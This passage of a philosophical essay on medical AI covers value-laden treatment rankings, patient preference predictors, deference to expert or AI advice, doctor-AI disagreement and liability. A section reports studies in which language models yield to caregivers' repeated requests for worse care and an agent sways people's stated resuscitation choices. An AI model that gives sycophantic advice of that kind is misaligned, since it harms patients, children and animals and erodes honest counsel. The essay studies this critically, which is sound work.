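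Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019) raises three objections to McDougall's argument. The first is that Watson was machine learning rather than AI, and that calling it AI makes it sound more threatening. This does not affect the argument, because most people count machine learning as a kind of AI, and a ranking by survival favours treatment A whatever the software is called.

Di Nucci also argues that McDougall underrates personalisation, because a system that can process huge amounts of data may be better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of how patients differ. McDougall does not think AI must be impersonal, though, and Di Nucci's point is a fair objection only to people who do. McDougall's reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), stresses that such systems bring both risks and opportunities. The two agree that AI could take patients'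 values into account but disagree about how much it matters that Watson did not.

Di Nucci's remaining objection is that McDougall confuses evidence with decisions. On this view, Watson supplies evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient then decide. Respecting autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision, but not in the advice. Di Nucci also worries that mixing a patient's values into the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

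The distinction is useful, but a ranking contains more than evidence. "Six years with numb hands, or five years without" is evidence that both the pianist and the man who would barely notice can use. To rank A above B, the system must also assume that q is above 0.83. Di Nucci is right that a patient should be able to see the medical facts separately from anyone's values. The system could show the two forecasts first, then add that A is better for people who value a year with numb hands at more than about 83% of a healthy year. That would meet McDougall's complaint without hiding anything.

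Di Nucci also points out that doctors have always framed options in ways that push patients towards one of them. Critics should therefore compare an AI's ranking with what doctors do, rather than with an ideal conversation. But oncologists differ in their priorities, and one system can apply the same priority to every patient. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) warns that the values in such a system come from the people who program it.

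How much harm a fixed ranking does is partly an empirical question. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest testing for value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices match their values. Researchers already use this test for patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people compare treatments. If most people with a q of 0.7 still chose A after seeing it in green at the top of a list, the list would be steering them away from what they want. If most chose B, McDougall's worry would be less pressing.

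The ranking matters more as the pressure to follow it increases. If the AI only lists the options in order, the pianist can ignore the list. If A is the default, he has to notice that it doesn't suit him and opt out. If he must follow the AI, whoever chose its measure has in effect decided how much weight to give his hands.

### Predicting what a patient would want

A value-flexible system could ask the pianist about his priorities, but an unconscious patient can't answer. In many countries a relative then has to decide as the patient would have decided, a standard called substituted judgement. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and relatives independently guessed their answers. Relatives guessed wrongly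 in about a third of the 19,526 pairs of answers.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical aid called the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A model would then use the correlations between these characteristics and treatment preferences to estimate what an unconscious patient would probably choose.

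Critics objected that a person's age and religion are not her reasons for choosing a treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a version that would learn from the individual, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would further train a large language model on material such as her emails, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires about her values.

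They illustrate the difference with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The survey-based predictor might indicate that most young women like her would want it to stop, while the personalised one might indicate, from her own writing, that she would want it to continue.

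Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and Gloeckler (2022), in *It takes a village to build a good algorithm*, also propose a predictor for intensive care, but only for patients who cannot decide for themselves. They say that an algorithm need not include patients' values as long as the patients can take part in the choice. McDougall would disagree, since a patient who can take part may still be reacting to a list built on other people's values.

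Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2023), in *Artificial intelligence paternalism*, warn that doctors and relatives may be tempted to hand a painful decision over to such a predictor. Giving its answer priority over everyone else's would be a new kind of paternalism. In their response, *AI knows best?* (2023), Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno agree that safeguards are important. The danger is greater with language models because their predictions can sound equally confident whether or not they are well founded, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge.

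So far, predictions of patients' preferences are promising but not clearly better than a relative's. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that an early prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, about the same as relatives or slightly better. In another study, a model that drew on interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, but the study did not cover decisions about their own medical care. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) notes that no hospital had yet successfully put a predictor into practice. It attributes this to designs that try to reproduce a general advance directive and ignore the particular decisions that doctors face in, for example, a brain injury unit.

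A small study of advance care planning, in which people record their wishes before they fall seriously ill, shows how easy it is to overstate an AI's accuracy. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent, running on GPT-4o, to speak for them. Each person told the agent about their values and then decided, in five scenarios, whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The agent then gave its own recommendation.

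Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person changed their mind. The agent therefore matched only 56 of the original choices (75%). Guessing the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53.

Those nine people may have reconsidered and reached a better answer, which is one purpose of advance care planning, or they may have given in to a fluent argument. Either way, if an AI changes what people say they want, their agreement isn't proof that it predicted their wishes well.

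### If the predictions became accurate

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that substituted judgement combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with a moral claim, that others ought to act on the answer. If these systems improved until they were nearly always right, they would answer the factual question. They would also remove much of McDougall's complaint, because an AI with the correct q for the pianist would recommend B.

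Accuracy this high would be hard to confirm. Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never wakes up, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues therefore propose testing predictors against healthy people's answers to imagined scenarios, as researchers have already done with relatives' predictions. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. A model that has learned what a woman wanted at 50 may be wrong about what she would want at 70 with heart failure.

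Some critics would object even to a perfect predictor. *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making* (2026) argues that a predicted probability is different from a decision the patient has made. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, helps explain the disagreement. A good predictor supports autonomy if autonomy means that a decision fits the patient's values, but not if it means that the patient weighs the options and decides.

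This objection also applies to a relative's guess, as the survey's discussion notes. So when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, it gives no reason to prefer a less accurate relative to a more accurate AI. It is a better reason to help people make their choices earlier, while they still can. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) argues for digital tools that help people choose, instead of tools that infer what they would have chosen.

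Patients may also care who decides. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.8% of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. If S was one of these people, leaving the decision to her family would respect her wishes even if they chose the wrong treatment. Earp and colleagues therefore want people to be able to refuse the predictor in advance, or to choose what information it may use.

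The bookkeeper's case is different because she can speak for herself. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) asks whether accurate predictors might one day lead doctors to overrule the considered preferences of competent patients, though it does not recommend this. If an AI that is right about 95% of patients predicts that she wants the statin but she refuses it, her refusal is strong evidence of what she wants, and she may be one of the 5%. The mismatch is a good reason to check that she understands the choice. If she does, the doctor doesn't need a prediction. Even if the AI were right about her, choosing for herself might have value beyond getting what she wants.

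### Advice that pleases the user

A participant in Sim and colleagues' study said that the agent "just followed what I want". That may be a virtue in an agent that speaks for a patient, but it can be dangerous in a medical adviser, because people sometimes want treatments that will harm them or someone in their care. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot tends to agree with its user at the expense of good advice.

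Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (October 2026), using cases where someone seeks advice on another's behalf. They built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and similar sources, divided equally between children, older adults and animals. Each case had a recommended course of care and a worse alternative. Another AI model played the parent, adult child or pet owner. In some conversations the caregiver stated no preference, and in others, with the same medical facts, the caregiver asked for the worse option and kept asking for up to five turns.

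The researchers then looked at the cases where a model gave appropriate advice when first asked a neutral question. The table shows how often the model gave inappropriate advice in those cases by the fifth turn.

| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver asks for worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
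| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most models resisted at first. When a caregiver wanted worse care, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first answer and 42.0% after one more message. In one conversation it offered acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's ordinary spit-up while stating the medical objections to it. Testing only the first answer would miss most of this problem.

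The caregivers' tone mattered much less than their request. Emotional pressure, appeals to authority and other styles of speaking raised the rate of inappropriate advice by only 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points when the caregiver didn't ask for worse care. But practical worries had a large effect when combined with such a request. GPT-5.6 Sol gave inappropriate advice in 65.2% of cases when a caregiver asked for worse care and stressed that the recommended care would be hard to manage.

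An AI judge made these ratings, and it may have exaggerated the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about children and older adults. On the matched cases, one trainee found that a request for worse care raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 percentage points and the other found a rise of 16.7, while the AI judge found a rise of 46.7. The AI judge also rated between 78.0% and 91.4% of the failures, depending on the model, as potentially causing moderate or severe harm. The simulated caregivers were designed to be persistent, so the study can't show how often real families receive bad advice in this way.

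A good adviser can avoid both Watson's fault, which is paying too little attention to what the user wants, and sycophancy, which can seem like paying too much. It uses the patient's values to rank the treatments and the medical facts to predict their outcomes. When the pianist says that he would hate to lose the feeling in his hands, the AI should change its ranking of A and B but keep its forecast of six years and five, however often he asks.

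The adviser must also know whose values it is using. Mishra and colleagues compared 112 of the cases about older adults in two forms, one where the patient asked for the worse option and one where the patient's adult child did. Inappropriate advice rose by almost the same amount in both, 35.4 percentage points for patients and 33.4 for their children. Some of the "inappropriate" advice to patients may have been defensible, since a competent adult can reasonably accept a medically worse option for something she values more. That reasoning doesn't let a son choose worse care for his mother because he finds her treatment inconvenient. Yet when a son or daughter wanted worse care, the models rarely asked what the patient wanted or suggested finding out. They did so in 12.6% of the first inappropriate answers, and in 17.5% of the final answers in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate.

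An instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the cases about children where caregivers combined a request for worse care with one of the speaking styles, the instruction cut the rate of inappropriate advice from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

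## When is it reasonable to follow advice one cannot check?

Even if an AI system had a perfect description of the bookkeeper's values and its forecasts were never skewed toward what she wanted to hear, she couldn't check its advice. The clinic's system estimates her risk from the records of many thousands of other people, and she would need years of training to judge how well it does so. Patients have always been in much the same position with doctors, so philosophers were asking when to trust an expert long before anyone built a medical AI.

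### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential answer, originally to explain when people should obey a government. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He holds that a legitimate authority serves the people who follow it by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

According to the normal justification thesis, a person has reason to follow a source if she would comply better with her own reasons by following it than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The bookkeeper wants to avoid a heart attack, but she also wants to avoid aching legs and pointless tablets. She has reason to follow the AI if she is more likely to make the choice those reasons support by following it than by working it out herself.

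The test can give different results for different people. Raz points out that an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to accept the government's authority on the safety of drugs, although most people have one. A source can also make accurate forecasts and still fail the test, because the test refers to a person's own reasons. An AI that ranks cancer treatments by survival would fail it for the pianist, who would give up a year of life to keep the feeling in his hands.

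According to the pre-emption thesis, an authority's directive replaces the person's own reasons rather than adding to them. Suppose the AI has already taken muscle aches into account and still recommends the statin. If the bookkeeper then gives its advice less weight because of the aches, she counts them twice.

A patient who defers to an AI may still reject a clear mistake. Raz's example is a long sum in which exactly one number includes a fraction. If the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it's wrong without redoing the addition. But a total out by several thousand may look fine. Similarly, a patient can tell that an AI has made a mistake if it recommends a drug she is allergic to, but not if it overestimates her risk of a heart attack by a third.

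Under the independence condition, no source, however good, has authority over matters that are more important to decide oneself than to decide correctly. A matchmaking program might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but many people would still want to make their own choice. Whether medical treatment is like marriage in this respect depends on the value of deciding for oneself.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. This is close to Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss. The objection would matter a great deal if an insurer wanted to compel the bookkeeper, but it doesn't affect the use of Raz's test to judge when following advice is prudent.

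### Authority over beliefs

The bookkeeper has to decide what to believe about statins before she can decide whether to take one. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) adapts Raz's theses to belief. On this account, a person should adopt a source's belief if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. The source's belief then replaces her other reasons. Zagzebski accepts that an object such as a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, so a medical AI could be one too. But she thinks authority between people is stronger because it also involves trust.

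Raz and Zagzebski both defend pre-emption, which means letting an authority's judgment replace one's own, on the grounds that it gives better results than weighing the two together. Suppose a patient who is wrong more often than her doctor makes up her own mind first, then gives the doctor's opinion some extra weight. She does as well as the doctor in cases where the extra weight changes her mind, but is wrong as often as before in the rest. She can match the doctor's record only by following the doctor every time.

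Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People who try to predict the color tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right in 62.5% of cases. Rats always choose green and are right in 75% of cases.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that these results don't support pre-emption. Someone who counted all her own reasons, but gave the expert's word so much weight that it always outweighed them, would do just as well as the rats. Someone who followed the expert except when she knew the expert was wrong would do better.

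Zagzebski gives the example of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. She says the patient may reject the instruction because she trusts the physician less than her own belief that the dose is too high. Lackey answers that this is simply weighing evidence, which pre-emption was supposed to rule out. Pre-emption also doesn't help a patient whose AI recommends a statin when her cardiologist advises against one. And if she later finds that the authority she followed was unreliable, she will have gathered no evidence of her own to rely on.

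Lackey's later paper *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) adds the danger of experts who prey on the people who defer to them. The philosopher Hexsel argues that a narrower version of the thesis, which allows people to disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, avoids this danger. The same problem could arise with AI. A drug company that owned an AI recommender would have a motive to make it favour the company's own drugs, and patients who had stopped considering other evidence would be slow to notice.

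Lackey concludes that an expert is an adviser, whose testimony is evidence to weigh along with everything else, as a juror weighs an expert witness's testimony. That seems the better description of an AI's recommendation to the bookkeeper. But it doesn't settle how much weight the recommendation deserves, and a recommendation from a source with a good record may deserve nearly all of the weight.

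### What to do about a disagreement

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI correctly answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, 90% of the time and a doctor does so 75% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the doctor is. Only the AI is right in 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%, of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5%. They therefore disagree in 30% of cases, and the AI is right in 75% of those (22.5 / 30).

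A numerical example illustrates Raz's argument. Out of 1,000 patients, a doctor who always follows the AI will be right about 900. Suppose she instead keeps her own view in 100 of the 300 cases where they disagree, and chooses those 100 no better than at random. She will be right in 25 of them, while the AI would have been right in 75, so her total falls to 850.

Disagreements between the doctor and the AI also show where another test would be most useful. The two disagree in 300 cases, and when they agree, they are right in 675 of 700 cases, or 96.4%. The philosopher Arnon Keren similarly argues against Zagzebski that a person who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgement instead of adopting the expert's belief. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that the person does best to follow the expert in this as well. Keren's suggestion is still useful in medicine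 because a doctor who suspends judgement can often repeat the scan, though it helps less when treatment can't wait.

The AI's answer may also be more likely to be right than the doctor's but less safe to act on. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack, the AI disagrees, and there is a three-in-four chance that the AI is right. The remaining one-in-four chance of a heart attack is far too high to send the patient home.

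Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, the doctor must be more likely than the AI to be right about the patient in front of her. Her 75% accuracy is an average, and sometimes she will have good reason to think this case is different.

The doctor may have information that the AI lacks. Perhaps the patient has just told her about a drug that isn't in the record, and doctors who know about it are right 97% of the time. If she then disagrees with the AI, she will be right 78% of the time, even if the AI is still 90% accurate.

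The patient may also belong to a group for whom the AI is less accurate. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time for people with a rare blood disorder, because its developers had few such records, while the doctor is still right 75% of the time. The doctor will then be right in two thirds of their disagreements. If these patients make up 5% of the total, the AI can still be right 90% of the time overall, so its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

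Researchers can sometimes identify in advance the conditions under which an AI is likely to fail. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), suggest warning doctors not to rely on an AI for the kinds of case in which people still do better. They add that someone outside the system would probably have to look for those cases, because the system is unlikely to identify them. Missed diagnoses are especially hard to find. A surgeon who operates and finds no tumour discovers the mistake at once, but a tumour that the AI missed may go unnoticed for years.

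The calculation changes if the AI and the doctor tend to make the same mistakes. This is likely because, as Froomkin and colleagues note, developers mostly train medical AI on doctors' judgements. The table compares independent errors with partly shared ones. In both columns the AI is right 900 times out of 1,000 and the doctor 750 times.

| Result | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
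| Both right | 675 | 725 |
| Only the AI right | 225 | 175 |
| Only the doctor right | 75 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 75 |

If the doctor and the AI make some of the same errors, the doctor has even less reason to override the AI, because it is right in 175 of their 200 disagreements. But their agreement is also less reassuring, because they are right in 725 of the 800 cases where they agree, or 90.6%, which is hardly better than the AI's 90% alone.

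A doctor can be right to overrule two AI systems that agree with each other if they tend to make the same errors. Suppose she has a 95% chance of being right about a patient before she consults two AI systems, each right 90% of the time, and both disagree with her. If the systems' errors are independent, the systems are right in 81% of such cases and she should give way. If the second system is effectively a copy of the first, its agreement adds no evidence, and she is right in 68% of such cases.

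All these exceptions support Lackey's view that people should keep weighing the evidence, but experiments with human-AI teams suggest that people are usually bad at recognising such exceptions in practice. The officers in the Kenyan trial seldom had a good reason for rejecting a serious alert outright. Feeling very certain doesn't justify overriding the AI unless the doctor is right more than 90% of the time when she feels that certain. A doctor or patient who can't name a specific reason why the AI's record doesn't apply to the case will therefore usually do best to follow its advice.

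### Black boxes

None of these calculations depends on how the AI works. Many medical AI systems are black boxes, meaning even their developers can't explain why a particular patient's data led to a particular answer. Some philosophers think this matters less than it seems.

Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Other treatments had plausible theories behind them but turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks that carefully testing an AI's accuracy on the particular task it will do is more important than explaining how it works.

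Durán and Jongsma reach a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an AI's output if there are good signs that the AI is reliable, such as thorough validation and a history of successful use. But they hold that being justified in believing the output does not by itself justify acting on it. If an AI reliably detects a tumour, the doctor and patient still have to consider whether to operate.

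A model can score well on tests and still give dangerous advice. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the model to decide who could go home, they might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers found the error because they could read the model's rules. A more accurate neural network might have learned the same thing without anyone noticing.

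London could reply that the hospital should test the model as it intends to use it, comparing patients whose care follows its advice with patients whose care does not. Such a trial could expose the error, but perhaps only after some people had died. Being able to inspect a model therefore helps people find dangers early, even if doctors don't need to understand each answer.

Another reply to London is that patients and doctors need reasons they can weigh. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who was away when her patient's test results arrived. A competent colleague tells her that the patient has pancreatic cancer but has no time to explain why. Matilda passes the diagnosis on to the patient. She is right, and her source is reliable, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who passes on a black box's diagnosis is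 in the same position.

Software that explains an AI's answers may not help people check them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites doubts about whether such explanations help people understand the system, and signs that they can make an answer seem better justified than it is.

But much of what Derek would want to know is about his illness and his options, not how the software works. A doctor could show him the scan, order a biopsy and explain what each treatment would involve. Similarly, the bookkeeper can weigh the AI's advice if she knows her risk with and without a statin, the chance of muscle aches, what the recommendation is meant to achieve, and how accurate the system has been for women like her.

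### When the doctor disagrees

Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient who arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. PE-TER, a fictional AI that performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather withhold them and monitor the patient closely. Blood thinners can stop a clot from growing but can also cause serious bleeding, and clinical guidelines don't settle which risk to take with a clot this small.

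Some ethicists think Dr Parker should defer, because an AI can draw on far more data than she can. Pozzi and colleagues reply that she has evidence PE-TER lacks. PE-TER has compared the patient with others who were stable and otherwise healthy, whereas she can see the patient's condition and has heard about a bad experience with blood thinners. Many laws and guidelines require that doctors be able to overrule an AI, but they don't specify when doctors should do so, and a doctor who dislikes algorithms could therefore reject good advice.

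The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that another doctor should give a second opinion when the doctor and the AI disagree about a diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues object that this could delay urgent treatment, and that the second doctor might disagree with both. The rule also assumes that no further check is needed when the doctor and the AI agree. Pozzi and colleagues cite Rosenbacke and colleagues' term "false confirmation" for cases in which both are wrong and their agreement makes the doctor more confident. In the table, both are wrong in 75 of the 800 agreements when errors are partly shared.

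Pozzi and colleagues recommend finding out what the disagreement is about rather than applying a standard rule. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently. They may also differ over values, since PE-TER's advice guards against the clot and hers guards against bleeding. Dr Parker might then choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise between the two plans.

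Looking for the source of the disagreement is good advice, but a compromise isn't necessarily better than either plan. A short course carries some risk of bleeding and may not treat the clot. If PE-TER has compared the patient with the wrong group, Dr Parker has a good reason to override it altogether. If the patient fears bleeding more than the clot, the choice belongs to the patient. The example is also easy for the doctor, because PE-TER is no better than she is. If it were right much more often, she would need more than a hunch to depart from it, and a hurried doctor would probably need a default rule for when she had nothing else to go on.

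Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that doctors have professional freedom only because it helps them serve their patients. A patient may refuse a statin for a bad reason or no reason, because it's her life, but a doctor can't appeal to her own autonomy to justify following a hunch over an AI that would help her patient. If the doctor has arguments that the AI's advice is wrong for this patient, she may reject it and sometimes must. Funer and Wiesing add that she can do this only if she knows enough about the system, has the skill to fit its output into her decision, and is free to depart from it.

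### Liability for overriding an AI

The threat of a lawsuit could take away that freedom. A doctor in the United States commits malpractice if she harms a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would. Froomkin and colleagues predict that once an AI is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, courts will expect doctors to use it.

They base this on how courts have treated other technologies. In the 1932 case of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand ruled that it was negligent to go to sea without a working radio to receive storm warnings, even though carrying one was not yet general practice. Courts were slower to question the customs of doctors, but that has been changing. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held that an eye doctor should have given a patient under 40 a cheap test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young.

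If using the AI becomes the standard of care, a doctor who overrides it takes what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". Following it is much safer for her, unless its advice is obviously absurd. The doctor described earlier, who has private information, is right in 78 out of 100 disagreements with the AI, so her patients do better if she overrides it. But in the other 22 cases, a lawyer could show that she had rejected a correct answer from a source with a better record. If she follows the AI, more patients will get the wrong answer, but she will have met the standard. The law could therefore discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

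Courts can also commit doctors to a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that prediction, but Froomkin and colleagues report that malpractice verdicts continued.

They worry most that if doctors nearly always follow the AI, new medical records will mostly contain the results of its own recommendations. If it consistently misdiagnosed a certain set of symptoms, few doctors would try another treatment, so there would be little data to show that one worked better. They therefore want the law to require a doctor's meaningful participation. They admit that this would be expensive and that a doctor may sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis. Today's patients might thus get slightly worse care so that future patients have a more reliable system. Having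 doctors independently diagnose a smaller group of patients might provide much of the same protection for less money, and they consider a control group as one option.

The law may not develop as they predict. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that an AI's better statistics should create a duty to rely on it only if an institution has endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to make an informed judgement about the individual patient. Under such a rule, Dr Parker could defend her decision by recording that her patient had a history of bleeding and that PE-TER's advice was based on otherwise healthy people.

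## Is deciding for oneself worth more than the health gained?

A patient who can't check an AI's advice will usually get better results by following it if its record is better than hers. But she may care about more than results. Raz's exception covers matters that are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Whether medical treatment is one of them depends on why deciding for oneself is valuable.

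Philosophers have defended three reasons for letting people decide for themselves. The first is that people who do so may get better results. The second is that choosing may be part of a good life, even when it leads to worse results. The third is that other people may owe it to a person to let her choose, whatever the results. A more accurate AI seriously weakens only the first reason.

### Choosing as a way to get better results

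Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may be the best judges of what will make them happy, so they tend to do better when others let them choose. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, points out that this argument gives choice no value of its own. On this view, the bookkeeper would lose nothing if someone else could make her just as happy by choosing for her.

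Mill also considers how far a person should follow custom, which, like an AI's advice, is a guide drawn from other people's experience. He accepts that custom has some claim to deference but gives three reasons not to simply follow it. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be "correct, but unsuitable to him". And even if a custom is good and suits a person, they don't develop their own judgement by following it merely because it is the custom.

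A better AI weakens the worries about narrow experience and unsuitable advice. Developers can train a system on more kinds of patient, test it on people like the bookkeeper, and have it ask how much she would mind aching legs. For now she knows her values better than any system can infer them, which gives her a reason to tell the AI what she values but no reason to reject its forecast of her risk. If a system could ever predict her risk and identify her values more accurately than she could, the argument from results would favour deferring to it.

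### Choosing as part of a good life

The worry about undeveloped judgement remains however accurate the AI is. Mill grants that a man who let others choose his plan of life might stay on a good path and out of harm's way. "But what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" he asks. A person who chooses his own plan has to observe, reason, decide and stick to his decision, and Mill thinks these abilities grow with use, as muscles do. He thinks developing them is one of the main ingredients of human well-being, so someone who never used them would have a poorer life even if every choice made for him turned out well.

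The philosopher Thomas Hurka offered a different explanation in 1987. He thinks it is good for people to shape what happens, and that a person shapes more of it when she chooses among several options. If the clinic offers the bookkeeper only a statin and she accepts it, she is responsible for taking the statin. If it also offers another drug, a change of diet and no treatment, and she still picks the statin, she is also responsible for rejecting the other three. An AI that showed her only the best option would therefore deprive her of that further responsibility, even if she would have picked the same option anyway. The options must differ in ways that matter to her, though, because ten more brands of the same statin would add nothing worth having.

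Neither argument gives the bookkeeper much reason to choose her own statin. Mill is concerned with a person's whole plan of life, and she can develop her judgement at work, in her marriage and in raising a child without working out her own cardiac risk. If the AI saves her a week of reading about cholesterol, she may have more time for decisions she cares about.

The pianist loses more if someone else decides for him. When he chooses between six years with numb hands and five years without, he is also deciding how much of his life should be about music. There may be no correct answer for an AI to find. He may know exactly what each option involves, find that neither is better overall, and choose by deciding what sort of person he wants to be in the time he has left. Choosing for oneself therefore tends to matter most in preference-sensitive decisions, where medical accuracy also helps least.

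### Choosing as something others owe to a person

The third claim comes from the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a dignity others must respect whatever the consequences. Darwall defends a version in which people have the authority to demand that others let them make their own choices, within limits.

Darwall's example is a daughter who won't eat her vegetables. When she is small, her parents can reasonably consider only what is good for her. If she comes home in middle age and they urge her to eat her broccoli over her protests, they disrespect her. They may have allowed for how much she values making her own decisions and still concluded that she would be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they are almost certainly wrong about that, but he objects mainly to their treating her decision as their own.

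An AI that was always right about broccoli would give the parents better information but no more authority over their daughter. However, her right to decide what she eats is a claim against other people, so it is a reason for her parents to stop urging her and not a reason for her to leave the broccoli on her plate. Similarly, the bookkeeper's right to decide about the statin gives her no reason to refuse it.

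### The experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A woman floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would believe she was making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. He thought they also want to be a certain kind of person and to live in contact with the real world.

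If Nozick is right that there is more to a good life than pleasant experience, people who feel happy after deferring to an AI may still have lost something. But people may refuse Nozick's experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it, about half chose to stay.

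Even if everyone would refuse the machine, this would prove little about medical AI, because the health an AI provides is real. If the bookkeeper follows the AI's advice and avoids a heart attack, her heart really is undamaged. Someone might also refuse the machine because she wants real friends, without caring who chooses her medicines.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world any result that its user would have produced, and which is much closer to a very good AI recommender. He found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". That worry seems right for a machine that chose a woman's career and husband, but much less so for one that adjusted her blood pressure tablets. Nozick's examples suggest that doing things oneself has some value, but they don't show how much health is worth giving up for it.

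### Four ways to weigh agency against health

If the AI only advises the bookkeeper and she decides, she gives up little or no agency. She gives up more if she joins a programme that decides for her. There are four main views on how much this loss should count against a gain in health.

1. It has no independent weight. Choosing matters only if it leads to better health or makes her happier.
2. It has a finite weight, so a large enough gain in health can outweigh it.
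3. There is a threshold. Health gains below some high level never justify the loss, and gains above it always do.
4. Agency has absolute priority, so no gain in health justifies any loss of it.

With a finite weight, the rule is that she should follow the AI if H > w × A. H is the expected health gain in QALYs, and A is the share of her say over the decision that she would lose, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The weight, w, is the number of QALYs that keeping her full say is worth.

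Suppose a programme would choose and adjust all the bookkeeper's heart medicines. She would gain 0.3 QALYs, or about 110 days in full health, compared with choosing them herself with a doctor's help. She could still tell the programme what to aim for, such as avoiding muscle aches, so she puts her loss of agency, A, at 0.5. If w is 0.4, that loss is equivalent to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 QALYs. This is less than the health gain, so she should join. If she had no say at all, A would be 1 and the loss would be equivalent to 0.4 QALYs, so she should decline.

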